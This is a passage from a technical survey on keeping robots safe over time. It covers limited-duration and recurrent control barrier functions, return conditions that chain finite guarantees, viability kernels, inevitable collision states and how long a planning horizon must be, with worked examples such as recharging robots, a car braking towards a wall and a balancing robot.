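I is the light intensity at the robot's position, λ sets how strongly the light affects the battery, and Ic is the intensity at which charging and consumption balance. When I equals Ic, w equals E and the charge stays constant. The charge rises in brighter light and falls in dimmer light. The model reproduced the exponential shape of the charging and discharging curves in 24 hours of data from a solar-powered robot. It can also represent a charging station as a small bright patch.

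The barrier function in this version is (Echg − E)(E − Emin), without ρ. It is positive as long as the charge lies between the minimum and a chosen upper level, Echg. A command affects the charge only indirectly, by changing the robot's position and therefore the light it receives. The command therefore has no immediate effect on how fast the barrier function changes, and the controller can't use it to satisfy the usual condition. Notomista and Egerstedt instead constrain a second function, built from the first one and its rate of change. The command does immediately affect how fast this second function changes.

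The method depends on the light varying with position. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, a command's effect on the constraint is proportional to how steeply the light varies at the robot's position. In uniform light, moving does not affect the constraint, however low the battery is. A robot on a large, evenly dim area would therefore get no direction from the constraint, whereas a robot that knows ρ can drive home from anywhere.

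The constraint also doesn't make a robot stay until it is fully charged, so Notomista and Egerstedt add a second, softer constraint that drives the charge up to Echg. The penalty for violating it is larger once the robot has started to charge. This replaces the "stay until 0.92" rule without adding a separate mode. In a simulation of one robot exploring an area, removing the second constraint made the robot visit the charging regions more often and deviate more from its task overall. In an experiment on the Robotarium, seven robots used the full method to monitor an area of 4.5 by 3.5 metres, and their measured charge stayed within the bounds.

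### What the finite version gains

If ρ is known, the charger works, and the robot can reduce ρ by 0.01 per time unit, then an invariant set is available for the same battery. The limited-duration version therefore needs some other advantage.

The limited-duration condition lets the robot return more slowly. At the edge of the safe set, it requires ρ to fall at 0.00775 per time unit, compared with 0.01 for the invariant version. The strictest requirement comes slightly earlier, at the edge of the start set, where the rate is 0.00825, so a robot that is 17% slower than the formula for ρ assumes can still satisfy the condition. The constant β determines the slack, as the table shows for T = 50 and a robot that leaves its charger with 0.92. The last column assumes that the robot drives straight out, with ρ rising at 0.01 per time unit, and that α doesn't slow it down before it reaches the edge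 of the start set.

| β | Minimum E − ρ in the start set | Rate at which ρ must fall at its edge | Time before it must turn back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.0073 | 9.6 |
| 0.005 | 0.65 | 0.0082 | 13.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.0096 | 17.4 |
| close to 0 | 0.55 | 0.0100 | 18.5 |

As β approaches zero, the start set grows to fill the safe set, B is no longer allowed to rise at the edge, and the condition becomes that of an ordinary barrier function. A larger β permits a slower return but makes the robot turn back sooner.

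The invariant version can provide the same slack with a longer range. If the robot can change ρ by at most 0.00825 per time unit, its designer can multiply ρ by 1.21 in the ordinary barrier function. The robot can then travel outwards for 18.5 time units and back for another 18.5, which uses all 37 time units in its battery. With the limited-duration function and β = 0.005, it has to turn back after 14.8. It gets home with more energy in reserve, but a designer who wants a reserve can raise Emin. So for this battery, and with a known ρ, the relaxed condition has no advantage in range or required speed.

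The invariant version still has problems. *Design of robotic swarms for long-term environmental monitoring* (Notomista, 2023), a set of lecture slides that still uses E − Emin − ρ, describes ρ as an upper bound on the energy needed to reach the charger. A designer therefore doesn't need to know the exact energy, but the bound must never be too low. The slides also raise the question of whether the controller can always find a command when the energy constraint is combined with several tasks.

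The better argument for the finite version is that a robot can learn B without a formula for ρ. For the battery, Ohnishi and colleagues outline a method that assigns a cost close to zero while the energy is between Emin and Emax, and at least 1 otherwise. The robot then learns the value function of some policy in a model where the battery drains at rate Kd away from the charger and recharges there. Ohnishi and colleagues state that claims similar to Proposition 2 hold if the resulting start set is not empty for some T longer than the battery's life.

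Ohnishi and colleagues add that the policy "can be anything" as long as the start set is not empty, but this condition excludes most policies. To stay safe for longer than the battery lasts, a policy has to find the charger and use it at least once. The learner therefore needs a policy that can already recharge. Ohnishi and colleagues didn't test this version. They used the hand-written B for the six robots and learned a barrier function only for the cart-pole, which has no charger.

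## The return condition: when finite guarantees chain without end

The recharging robots could keep working because each charge brought their energy back to at least its level when the previous guarantee began. The same argument applies to any robot that keeps returning to its start set before the current guarantee expires, even without a battery or a barrier function. If the robot's model is fixed and deterministic, the converse also holds, so a robot that can stay safe forever meets the return condition for some start set.

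### The theorem

A *control signal* is a schedule of commands over time. Let C be a start set inside the safe set O, and let δ be a fixed positive time. Suppose that from every state in C, some control signal keeps the robot in O and brings it back to C after at least δ and at most T. Then from every state in C, some control signal keeps the robot in O forever.

The proof applies the condition repeatedly. From any state in C, the robot can apply the signal that the condition provides, which keeps it in O and brings it back to C. It can then do the same from the new state, and so on indefinitely. Each trip from C back to C, which we call a *leg*, lasts at least δ, so n legs last at least nδ, which exceeds any given time once n is large enough. The legs therefore cover all future time, and since the robot stays in O during each leg, it never leaves O.

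The proof doesn't use the upper limit T. A robot relying on a limited-duration guarantee needs the limit because, under the first theorem of Ohnishi and colleagues, the count restarts only if the robot returns before the guarantee expires.

For the robot on the track, suppose the charger adds 0.5 percentage points per second. Let C contain every state with at least 80% charge and at most 500 metres from the charger, and let T be 600 seconds. The hardest starting state is 80% charge at 500 metres. The robot drives home in 500 seconds, arrives with 30%, and needs another 100 seconds to recharge to 80%. It is in C again after exactly 600 seconds, and its charge never falls below 30%. If it starts closer, it finishes sooner and can wait at the charger, so δ can be a minute. If it starts at the charger with 80%, it can also work up to 250 metres away and still recharge in time.

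A single control signal has to keep the robot safe and also bring it back. Suppose a robot with a ten-minute battery stands fully charged on one bank of a river. Its charger is on the other bank, and its owner forbids it to enter the water. It can obey by standing still for eight minutes, or it can wade across, recharge, and return to its post with a full battery in the same time. One signal keeps the robot safe and another brings it back, but no signal does both, and the robot can't stay safe for longer than ten minutes.

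### Why the legs need a minimum length

Without δ, a robot could return infinitely often in a finite time. Suppose a robot without brakes is rolling towards a cliff edge at 1 metre per second, and C is every position short of the edge. From any position in C, the robot can cover half the remaining distance and still be in C. If it starts a metre from the edge, these moves take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on. The robot completes infinitely many safe moves within one second, then goes over the edge.

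A closed start set, meaning one that contains its limit points, also rules this out. The edge would belong to C, and the condition would fail there because a robot at the edge can't return. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada, 2026) proves that no δ is necessary for a closed and bounded set when the robot follows one fixed control rule. The proof always uses the latest return within the time allowed. If the return times converged to some moment, the robot would also be in the set at that moment, since the set is closed. That moment would be a later return than the ones used, which is a contradiction.

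This argument doesn't carry over directly to a robot that may choose a new control signal at each return, because the latest return under the old signal may not lie on the path it then takes. *Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) covers that case by noting that if the return times converge to a finite time, the limiting state is in the closed set, so the robot can start a new leg from there. Ohnishi and colleagues also require a closed start set, so their setting doesn't strictly need δ either. δ is still convenient for a recharging robot, since a charge takes minutes and the designer can read δ off the charging time.

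### Remembering the leg

A policy, as defined so far, turns the current state into a command. The theorem guarantees only a control signal, which is weaker. Suppose the track robot is 100 metres from the charger with 70% charge. It may have left the charger with 80% and be on its way out, or it may have started 200 metres away with 80% and be on its way back. The state is the same in both cases, but the correct commands are opposite.

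A robot that uses both legs therefore has to keep track of which one it is on. A single stored bit, such as "heading home", or a clock that shows how long the robot has been away may be enough. The charging rule in the six-robot simulation needed similar memory to let a charged robot leave. A designer can often avoid this memory by having the robot take the quickest safe way back from every state outside C. But the robot would then turn for home as soon as it left C, so it would monitor a forest poorly.

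### The converse

If a robot's dynamics are deterministic and don't change over time, every state from which the robot can stay safe forever belongs to a set that meets the return condition.

Let K be the *viability kernel*, the set of all states from which some control signal keeps the robot in O forever. If the robot starts in K and follows such a signal for a time δ, the rest of the signal still keeps it in O forever, so the state it has reached is also in K. The robot has therefore returned to K without leaving O. Since this holds for every state in K and any δ up to T, K meets the return condition.

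Fixed dynamics are needed only for the claim that the state reached after δ is in the same K. If the ground floods during that time, a state that was safe at the start may become unsafe. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) allows for this by letting the set of states from which a safe trajectory exists vary with time.

The converse still holds under bounded disturbances, provided the requirement covers all of them. *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control* (2015) uses a discrete-time model of an economy that must avoid crashes. At each step a bounded disturbance moves the growth rate, and a bounded correction must bring it back into a chosen set. This is the return condition with legs of one step. The largest such set, if one exists, contains exactly the starting points from which the economy can always avoid a crash. If the permitted corrections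 are too small for the disturbances, there may be no such set.

The converse makes the theorem exact, but it gives a designer little help. It shows only that K works as a start set, and usually nobody can compute K. The designer still has to show that the start set of a particular barrier function, for a particular T, meets the condition.

### Invariance in pieces

If we choose one leg for each state in C, the set W of all states on these legs is invariant. From any state in W, the robot can follow the rest of a chosen leg to C and then begin the next one, so it never leaves W. W also lies inside O because every leg does.

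Suppose each leg on the track is a drive straight home followed by a recharge. W then contains every state within 500 metres whose charge is at least 30% plus 0.1 percentage points per metre. At 400 metres, the minimum charge is 70%, compared with 60% for the invariant set found by inspection in the first section. Chaining the finite guarantees therefore produces a set of the same shape, with a minimum charge ten percentage points higher.

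The return condition can therefore hold only if the safe set contains an invariant set, so finite guarantees can't keep a robot safe forever where none exists. But the argument can spare a designer the work of finding that set and describing it with a function. The designer can pick a simple C, such as "80% and within 500 metres", and check finite legs from it without working out the shape of W, which may be very awkward.

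A related shortcut is a *backup policy*, a manoeuvre that ends in a known invariant set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that a finite safe trajectory proves safety if its endpoint lies in such a set. The return condition requires only that the robot can start another leg from where the last one ended, not that it can stay there.

Someone still has to check a leg from each of the infinitely many states in C. Researchers studying recurrent sets try to do this with finite computation.

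### Recurrent sets

A set is *τ-recurrent* if a robot that starts in it may leave but returns within a time τ every time. If the robot has a choice of commands, the set qualifies as long as some control signal achieves this. Siegelmann and colleagues show that for a closed, bounded set under a fixed control rule, one return from each state is enough to guarantee that the robot keeps returning forever.

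Recurrence alone says nothing about where the robot goes between visits. Siegelmann and colleagues also bound how far it can get. If the state changes at a speed of at most F inside the set, the robot strays from the set by at most

F(e^(Lτ) − 1)/L

within τ, where L measures how fast nearby trajectories can separate. With F at 1 metre per second and L at 0.5 per second, the bound is 3.4 metres for τ = 2 seconds and 295 metres for τ = 10. When L is zero, it is simply Fτ. A designer who leaves that much room between the set and any danger gets safe legs without examining them one by one, but for long legs the room required soon becomes absurd unless L is close to zero.

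Siegelmann and colleagues use these results to prove that systems settle to a resting point. They do not prove that robots stay out of danger, which would also require a condition on the unsafe states.

### Recurrent control barrier functions

Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions*, add that condition. Their function h is positive inside a set S and negative outside, like an ordinary control barrier function, but they restrict it over a stretch of time instead of at every instant. From each state x in S and in a band around it, some control signal must satisfy

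max over 0 < t ≤ τ of e^(γt) h(x(t)) ≥ h(x),

where γ is positive and may depend on h(x(t)). If the robot starts in S, the right-hand side is not negative, so at the best moment h(x(t)) isn't negative either and the robot is in S. If it starts outside, h is negative, and at some moment within τ it must have shrunk towards zero by a factor of at least e^(−γt). The set S is therefore τ-recurrent, and the robot can approach it from the band outside.

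For safety, S must contain no state from which the robot can reach the unsafe region within τ. Any path from S to the unsafe region has a last moment in S, and from there the robot needs more than τ to reach the unsafe region. A robot that always returns to S within τ therefore never reaches it. The track robot's C meets this condition with τ = 600 seconds, since a robot with 80% can't fall below 20% in that time whatever it does.

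Liu and Mallada's printed definition is weaker than their proof requires. It excludes only the states from which *every* control signal takes the robot into the unsafe region within τ. The robot by the river satisfies this definition with τ at eight minutes, because it can avoid harm for that long by standing still and can return by wading. But it cannot stay safe beyond ten minutes. The proof works if S excludes all states from which *some* signal leads to danger within τ, or if the definition requires the same signal to both avoid danger and return.

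Under some regularity conditions, h can be a simpler function, the distance to the edge of S, counted as negative outside S. The designer still has to find S but no longer has to invent a function. The result assumes that an ordinary control barrier function exists, that S contains that function's invariant set, and that τ is long enough. The designer doesn't need to know the control barrier function, but the invariant set has to exist, as the union argument requires.

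To find S, Liu and Mallada divide the states into cells. They simulate sampled control signals of length τ from the centre of each cell, and split the cell if the samples don't settle its status. Two trajectories that begin within r of each other and use the same signal stay within re^(Lt) of each other at time t, so if a trajectory succeeds with that much margin, the same signal works from every state in the cell. A computer can check the cells in parallel. But the procedure checks avoidance and return in separate stages, and a cell may pass each with a different signal, so the procedure has the same gap as the definition.

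They tested it on two aircraft flying at the same speed, only one of which can turn. The three state variables are the aircraft's relative position and heading, and a collision means coming within a distance of 1. They set τ to 1 second, sampled 3,000 signals per cell, and compared the result with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

| Finest cell size | Unsafe states found, Hamilton–Jacobi | Time | Unsafe states found, recurrent set | Time |
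|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.111 | 51% | 0.02 s | 100% | 0.13 s |
| 0.370 | 90% | 0.19 s | 100% | 0.61 s |
| 0.123 | 95% | 2.33 s | 100% | 3.19 s |
| 0.041 | 100% (reference) | 83.73 s | 100% | 19.75 s |

The recurrent method is slower on the three coarser grids and about four times faster on the finest. Its main advantage is that even a coarse answer covers the unsafe region, whereas a coarse Hamilton–Jacobi solution misses up to half of it. But the coverage percentages count only unsafe states correctly marked, so a method that marked every state as unsafe would also score 100%. Liu and Mallada report that their sets exclude some safe states. Shortening τ reduces the number of safe states excluded, but computing time rises roughly exponentially. The coverage and timing figures also come from runs with different values of γ.

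A problem with three state variables and a one-second horizon is very different from that of a robot that recharges after several minutes. Over several minutes, the margin re^(Lt) stays small only if L is near zero. L is near zero for the track robot while it drives, because its commands set its speed directly. But the method assumes smooth dynamics, and the battery's rate of change jumps at the point where the robot docks. A model with a smoother charger would satisfy this assumption, but L would be large near the charger.

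### Recurrent tracking functions

Another 2025 paper applies the idea to robots that plan with a simplified model. A planner may assume it can set a drone's velocity directly, although the motors can only accelerate the drone. A barrier function for the simplified model then yields a safe velocity, which a low-level controller makes the drone follow with some tracking error. To extend the safety guarantee to the real drone, engineers usually look for a function of this error that decreases at every moment, but such functions are hard to find.

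In *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions*, Liu and Mallada (2025) replace this with a measure V of the error that may rise for a while. Within each stretch of length τ, V must satisfy e^(βt)V(t) ≤ V(0) at some time t. They define S as the set of states where V is at most a constant times h, the simple model's barrier function. A robot close to an obstacle therefore needs a small tracking error to be in S. The robot may leave S between returns, but they prove that it never leaves the safe set.

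The assumptions are strong. The tracking error has to stay below M times its initial size times e^(−βt) at every moment, and β has to exceed α, the rate at which the simple model's barrier function may fall. Safety then follows from a direct estimate, which, as the paper's appendix notes, gives the same result without joining any legs. So the safety guarantee comes mostly from the assumed tracking, and the recurrence describes how the robot behaves.

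The appendix also shows that a robot can fail to return even when its errors shrink. In the example, a point moves along a line at speed 1 plus an error that decays to zero, and S requires both the position and the error to lie between −1 and 1. Starting at position 1 with no error, the point tracks its reference perfectly, leaves S at once, and never returns. Liu and Mallada therefore add the hypothesis that position and error return together. Similarly, the track robot must both reach the charger's position and leave with enough charge.

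Their experiment simulates a point accelerating in a plane with two circular obstacles. For tracking, they calculate β = 2.45 and M = 3.24. With α = 0.5, the starting error may be at most about 0.6 times the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the simulated point avoided both obstacles. With α = 1, the chosen start lay outside S, and with α = 5, β was smaller than α, which violates the requirement that β exceed α. The point entered an obstacle in both of these runs. The three runs illustrate the conditions but are too few to test how conservative they are, and the paper gives no computing times.

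### A filter that enforces the return

Even after a set is shown to be recurrent, a robot still needs a controller that returns it to the set. Van Wijk and colleagues built one that leaves the robot's own task controller in charge for as long as possible. They begin with the criterion that some choice of control makes a closed set C recurrent with time limit T if and only if the robot can get from every state in C back to C within T.

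Finding every state the robot could reach takes too much computation, so the method uses one fixed returning manoeuvre with a duration T_b, shorter than T. At each moment, the computer simulates this manoeuvre for T_b from the current state and evaluates h at the end. If the result is positive, the manoeuvre would return the robot to C. The controller treats this end value as a control barrier function and restricts the commands to keep it from becoming negative. The robot can therefore leave C, but only for states from which the manoeuvre would bring it back.

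This preserves the ability to return but doesn't trigger the return. The controller triggers it with a clock that starts when the robot leaves C and resets when it comes back. Once the clock reaches T − T_b, the manoeuvre takes over, with just enough time to finish. The clock is a published example of the memory that chained legs may need. It also turns recurrence back into invariance, because the filter keeps the robot in the set of states and clock readings from which it can still return in time.

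For example, suppose a drone moves along a line with a top speed of 1. It can determine its location only at positions between 0 and π, 2π and 3π, and 4π and 5π, and it must do so at least once every π time units. An ordinary barrier function for these regions would keep the drone in the first one forever. With recurrence, it may cross the gaps, each of which takes exactly π time units at full speed, and reach a goal at 9π/2.

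The main test is a simulated racing quadrotor in a vertical plane. It has to fly through two gates while bringing one of seven beacons into its camera's 30-degree field of view at least every 6 seconds. The returning manoeuvre takes 2.2 seconds, so the filter takes over from the racing controller after 3.8 seconds without a beacon in view. The filter took over twice. Near the first gate the quadrotor climbed and levelled out to see a beacon, and near the second it descended to see another. It passed through both gates and never exceeded the 6-second limit.

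In this test, each manoeuvre ends in a hover in front of a beacon, inside an invariant set that van Wijk and colleagues constructed beforehand. Their theory requires only a manoeuvre that takes C back to C, but the experiment doesn't test this weaker assumption. They report no computing time. The quadrotor has six state variables, and the filter must also compute how the manoeuvre's endpoint shifts with each of them. At every update, this means integrating 42 equations over a 2.2-second horizon for up to seven manoeuvres. The model contains no disturbances, and the paper shows a single run.

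The filter guarantees only that the quadrotor returns on time. That is enough if the only danger is losing its location for too long. If the quadrotor can also hit a gate or the ground, it has to avoid both throughout every leg, including the last 2.2 seconds, when the manoeuvre is in control. An additional barrier function could constrain the racing controller, but the designer would then have to show that some command always satisfies both constraints and that the manoeuvre avoids collisions wherever it begins.

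## When a long enough horizon is sufficient without a return

A designer can sometimes skip proving that a robot returns to its start set. If every robot that is bound to fail must do so within a known time, then a robot that can stay safe for longer than that can stay safe forever. Reading (a) of the claim, a safe policy for one fixed T, is then sufficient if T exceeds that time. Reading (b), a safe policy for every T, is also sufficient in a limited sense, under conditions that exclude examples like the unlimited battery.

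### A car and a wall

A guarantee of safety for one second can hold even when a crash is already certain. For example, a car is moving at 10 metres per second towards a wall 8 metres away, and its brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. If it brakes at once, it covers 7.5 metres in the first second, so it is safe for that second. But it needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits the wall after about 1.1 seconds, still moving at about 4.5 metres per second.

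A two-second horizon excludes such cases. Full braking stops the car in 2 seconds, and until then no other command would leave it further from the wall. So if any command keeps the car from hitting the wall for 2 seconds, full braking does too, and the car is then at rest. If standing still is safe, a car that can stay safe for 2 seconds from this speed can stay safe forever.

This is true of the car's state, but not of every policy that keeps the car safe for 2 seconds. From 25 metres away, the car can coast for 2 seconds without touching the wall, but it will then be 5 metres away at full speed and will crash. It could have stayed safe forever by braking earlier. A controller that relies on the two-second test must therefore repeat it continually and allow only commands after which the car would still pass.

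The recharging robots needed a horizon longer than their battery life for a similar reason. A track robot that can't reach its charger lasts at most 800 seconds, so one that can stay safe for longer must be able to reach it, and can stay safe forever as long as the charger works.

### Inevitable collision states

An *inevitable collision state* is a state from which every possible trajectory eventually leads to a collision. The car 8 metres from the wall is in such a state. If the safe set O consists of all collision-free states, removing the inevitable collision states from O leaves exactly the viability kernel K, the set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever.

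*A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) proposes that a robot deciding how to move should consider its own dynamics, the future behaviour of the objects around it, and an infinite time horizon. The wall example shows why the first of these criteria matters. For the second, suppose the wall is replaced by an object approaching the car at 5 metres per second. Standing still is no longer safe, so the car has to stop and then reverse until it matches the object's speed. This takes 3 seconds and a gap of 22.5 metres, so the two-second horizon is too short.

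Fraichard checked the criteria against robots that had worked among people and found that every robot violated at least one. Three museum and exhibition guides, Rhino, Minerva and Robox, allowed for their own braking but treated moving people as stationary. MAid, an automated wheelchair, predicted how people would move but ignored collisions beyond a time limit. None of these robots had noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that the people around them avoided the robots, which would make the robots' record weak evidence that a short horizon is enough.

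Many situations don't require an infinite horizon. Fraichard accepts the stopping time as the horizon when nothing else moves. That is long enough if the car can brake along any path it could otherwise drive. It may not be if swerving uses up the grip that the tyres need for braking. The car could then dodge one obstacle, drive for 2 seconds without a collision and be unable to stop before the next obstacle.

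Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, replaced the infinite horizon with a lower bound that depends on the situation. His example is a robot inside a trash compactor, whose moving plate will crush it unless it gets out at the side. The robot has to look ahead at least as long as it takes to decide and then escape. If the exit is 3 metres away, the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second and it takes half a second to decide, 3.5 seconds is enough. If the exit is 300 metres away, it needs just over five minutes. Since a plate can be arbitrarily wide and slow, no single horizon is long enough for every compactor.

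### Sets that shrink until they stop

For robots more complex than the car, a designer can look for a sufficient horizon by working out which states let the robot stay safe for one step, then for two, and so on. O_0 is the safe set O. O_1 contains the states in O from which some command leads to a state in O_0, O_2 contains those from which some command leads to a state in O_1, and so on. O_n is then the largest start set for a horizon of n steps. Each set lies inside the one before, because a robot that can stay safe for three steps can also stay safe for two.

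For example, a robot moves along a row of floor tiles towards a wall at up to 4 tiles per step. At the start of each step it can change its speed by 1. The table gives the number of free tiles the robot needs in front of it.

| Steps it must stay safe | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

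The last two rows are the same, so O_3 equals O_4. This means that from every state in O_3, some command keeps the robot in O_3, so it can stay safe forever. From any state outside O_3, the robot can't stay safe for even three steps. O_3 is therefore the viability kernel, and a three-step horizon is sufficient.

Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, studied this procedure for systems with bounded disturbances, where a command counts only if it works against every possible disturbance. He proved that a controller can keep the state in a region forever from at least one starting point if and only if the region contains a set that the procedure leaves unchanged. The return condition also requires this invariant set.

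Stopping the procedure early gives only an outer bound on the kernel. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies the method to ecosystems, notes that the sets O_n approximate the kernel from above, while any invariant set approximates it from below. If a designer has one of each, only the states between them are undecided. The same caution applies to Hamilton–Jacobi reachability when it is computed by repeated updates. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) guarantees its result only once the updates have converged, because a state that looks safe in one round may be found unsafe in a later one.

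### A loop among finitely many states

If a system has a finite number n of safe states and nothing disturbs the robot, a robot that can stay safe for n moves can stay safe forever. Over those n moves it makes n + 1 visits to safe states, counting the starting state, so it must visit at least one state twice. The moves between those two visits form a loop that the robot can repeat indefinitely.

The loop also satisfies the return condition, but nobody has to design it, and counting the states is enough to show that it exists.

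With disturbances, the robot may not be able to repeat its moves exactly, but a similar counting argument still works. Each of the sets O_1, O_2 and so on either equals the one before it or has at least one state removed. Only n states can be removed, so the sets stop shrinking after at most n rounds.

The count can give a much longer horizon than necessary. If we treat the Segway's 420,000 grid points as its only states and assume 100 moves per second, the loop argument requires a safe run of 70 minutes, though a Segway that is going to fall does so much sooner. At the same rate, a robot with six state variables and 178 billion points would need a run of 56 years. For the tile robot, three steps were enough however long the row of tiles was.

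### Safe for any length of time but not forever

A system with infinitely many states may be able to survive for any finite time but not forever. Suppose a system chooses any whole number n on its first step and then survives exactly n more steps. It can survive past any time T by choosing n larger than T, but it eventually fails whatever n it chooses.

The starting state is the only state that belongs to every set O_n, and every command leads away from it. If the system picks 1,000, for example, its next state doesn't belong to O_1001. Every other choice also leads to a state outside some O_n.

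A robot could be in the same position. Suppose the track robot has no charger, but can choose its battery drain once, at the start, from any rate above zero up to 0.1 percentage points per second. With a full battery, it can last a million seconds by choosing 0.00008, and a billion by choosing a rate a thousand times smaller. It can't last forever, because it can't choose a drain of zero. If it could keep lowering its drain after the start, it might never use up its 80 percentage points.

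Bertsekas points out that in such cases the policy has to depend on the number of steps required. Reading (b) allows this because it requires a policy for each T, but not the same one for every T.

The example also separates two definitions of an inevitable collision state. Under Fraichard's, every trajectory from the state eventually ends in a collision, but the collision times need not have a common limit. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (Janson, Hu and Pavone, 2018) requires each such state to have a finite deadline before which the robot is certain to collide whatever it does. If failure counts as a collision, the system that picks a number starts in an inevitable collision state under Fraichard's definition but not under the 2018 one. Where the definitions agree, a state that is safe for every T is also safe forever.

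### What closed and bounded sets exclude

The definitions agree if the dynamics are continuous and the sets of safe states and available commands are *compact*, which means closed and bounded when each state or command is a finite list of numbers. The robot that chooses its drain doesn't meet this condition because its set of options isn't closed: it can choose drains arbitrarily close to zero, but not zero itself. If zero were an option, the robot could choose it and last forever. If the lowest option were 0.01, the set would also be closed, and no choice would last longer than 8,000 seconds.

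The proof for discrete steps supposes that the robot can last any number of steps from its present state. For each n, there is then a plan that lasts n steps. Because the available commands form a compact set, a subsequence of these plans' first commands converges to an available command u. Because the dynamics are continuous, the states these commands lead to converge to the state that u leads to. From the state reached by the first command of an n-step plan, the robot can last n − 1 more steps. Since each set O_n, the states from which the robot can last n steps, is closed, the state after u belongs to all of them. The robot can therefore apply u and still last any number of steps. The same argument applies at each new state, so the robot can continue forever.

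Bertsekas's condition is that, from some n onwards, the pairs of state and command that allow n safe steps form a nonempty compact set. He shows that continuous dynamics with an added disturbance meet this condition if the region and the set of commands are compact and the sets of pairs never become empty. The safe set of a limited-duration barrier function, B < L/β, excludes its boundary, so to use this result a designer must replace the set with a slightly smaller closed one.

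*The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) proves a similar result in continuous time, for differential equations, and notes that its methods extend to systems with a choice of velocities. If the safe set is closed and bounded, and the dynamics are continuous with speed that grows at most linearly with the size of the state, then either some state is safe forever or there is a longest survival time, which at least one state attains. For the original track robot without a charger, on a finite track, that time is 800 seconds.

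Under these conditions, reading (b) is sufficient for at least one state to be safe forever, because if a safe policy exists for every T, there is no longest survival time. This conclusion does not apply to the unlimited battery in the first section because its charge had no upper bound.

When a robot can choose its commands, the continuous-time result also requires the velocities available at each state to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two available velocities is also available. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) lists this among the standard conditions. A motor that can only run at full speed forwards or backwards doesn't meet it, because the motor can't stand still, although it can come arbitrarily close by switching direction faster and faster.

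### One safe state may not be enough

Knowing that there is some state from which the robot can stay safe forever may be of little use. In a simplified model of a balancing robot, the tilt x changes at a rate of x + u, where u is the motor's effort, and the robot falls when x passes 1 or −1. With the motor off, it stays up for a time T from any tilt up to e^(−T), so reading (b) holds, but the only state that is safe forever is perfectly upright, which no real robot can hold.

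If the motor can supply any u between −0.5 and 0.5, the viability kernel contains all tilts up to 0.5 in either direction. Beyond 0.5, the robot is bound to fall, but this may take a long time.

| Starting tilt | Longest time before the fall |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.51 | 3.9 |
| 0.501 | 6.2 |
| 0.500001 | 13.1 |

No horizon is long enough to exclude every doomed state, because the survival time grows without limit as the tilt approaches 0.5. The set of states that can survive the horizon therefore keeps shrinking as the horizon grows, even though all the compactness conditions hold. A long enough horizon was sufficient for the car because its brakes stop it in a fixed time, so a doomed car must hit the wall before then.

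A finite horizon can still be long enough for practical purposes. With T = 10, the only doomed states that pass have tilts less than 0.00003 beyond the kernel, a margin smaller than most sensors could detect. Bertsekas and Aubin both have results that generalize this. If the safe set is compact and the other conditions hold, for any margin around the kernel, however small, some finite horizon excludes all doomed states outside that margin. Neither result gives the length of that horizon.

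### Why the horizon is hard to compute

To show that a horizon is sufficient, a designer has to know the longest time a robot can avoid failure once failure has become inevitable. For the car, this took one line of arithmetic because full braking is always the best response to a wall. A robot with several state variables usually has no such obvious best manoeuvre, so the designer has to find the kernel or a close approximation of it.

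Researchers usually run the shrinking procedure on a grid. As *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) explains, a compact safe set needs only finitely many grid points, so the procedure stops after finitely many rounds. But a robot moving from one grid point rarely lands exactly on another, so the method enlarges the set of places the robot can go until it contains at least one grid point. This allows moves that the real robot can't make. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes the result as an approximation from outside, which generally includes some unsafe states. Their share falls as the grid gets finer, but at any given resolution, we can't conclude anything about the real robot's horizon from the fact that the procedure stopped.

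Grids also require too much computation as the number of state variables grows, as the Segway example showed. In *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025) computed the states that are safe forever for a simulated car with four state variables, using a grid of 3.75 million points. For a robot arm with twelve state variables, they instead used a learned function, which had no formal guarantee. With this function, the arm failed in 4 of 15 trials.

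The same experiments show how planning further ahead affects safety. One version of the car's controller used model predictive control, which plans over a short horizon and replans at every step, with no information about which states are safe forever. It completed 80% of its two-second runs safely when it planned 0.1 seconds ahead, 90% at 0.2 seconds and 98% at 0.4 seconds. Wang and colleagues attribute its failures to short plans that let the car enter states from which it could no longer avoid the obstacle. The trend is encouraging, but 98% over two seconds does not show that 0.4 seconds is sufficient, and the runs are too short to reveal failures that take longer to develop.

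Some researchers compute a horizon for each obstacle instead of one for the whole robot. *The Nonlinear Velocity Obstacle Revisited* numerically solves a minimum-time problem for each static or moving obstacle to find the shortest horizon that still gives a conservative approximation of the inevitable collision states. This avoids computing the whole kernel, but a horizon that is sufficient for each obstacle separately may be too short for all of them together. For example, Fraichard adds a second moving plate to his compactor and finds states from which the robot can avoid either plate alone but not both.

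A designer who doesn't know the sufficient horizon could choose a very long one, but this takes more computation and often reduces performance. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) reports that in tests with small autonomous cars, a much longer horizon eliminated all collisions but made the safety controller take over from the driving controller far more often. With a limited-duration barrier function, a long horizon may be impossible because the start set may be empty, as it was for the cart-pole beyond 23 seconds.

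## Plans that always end in a safe resting state

A designer who can't compute a sufficient horizon can use a short one and restrict where each plan ends. The robot accepts a plan only if it ends in a state where the robot can safely stay, such as parked at a charger. The computer checks only a finite stretch of motion, but the safety guarantee still holds after the plan ends.

### Fallback and backup policies

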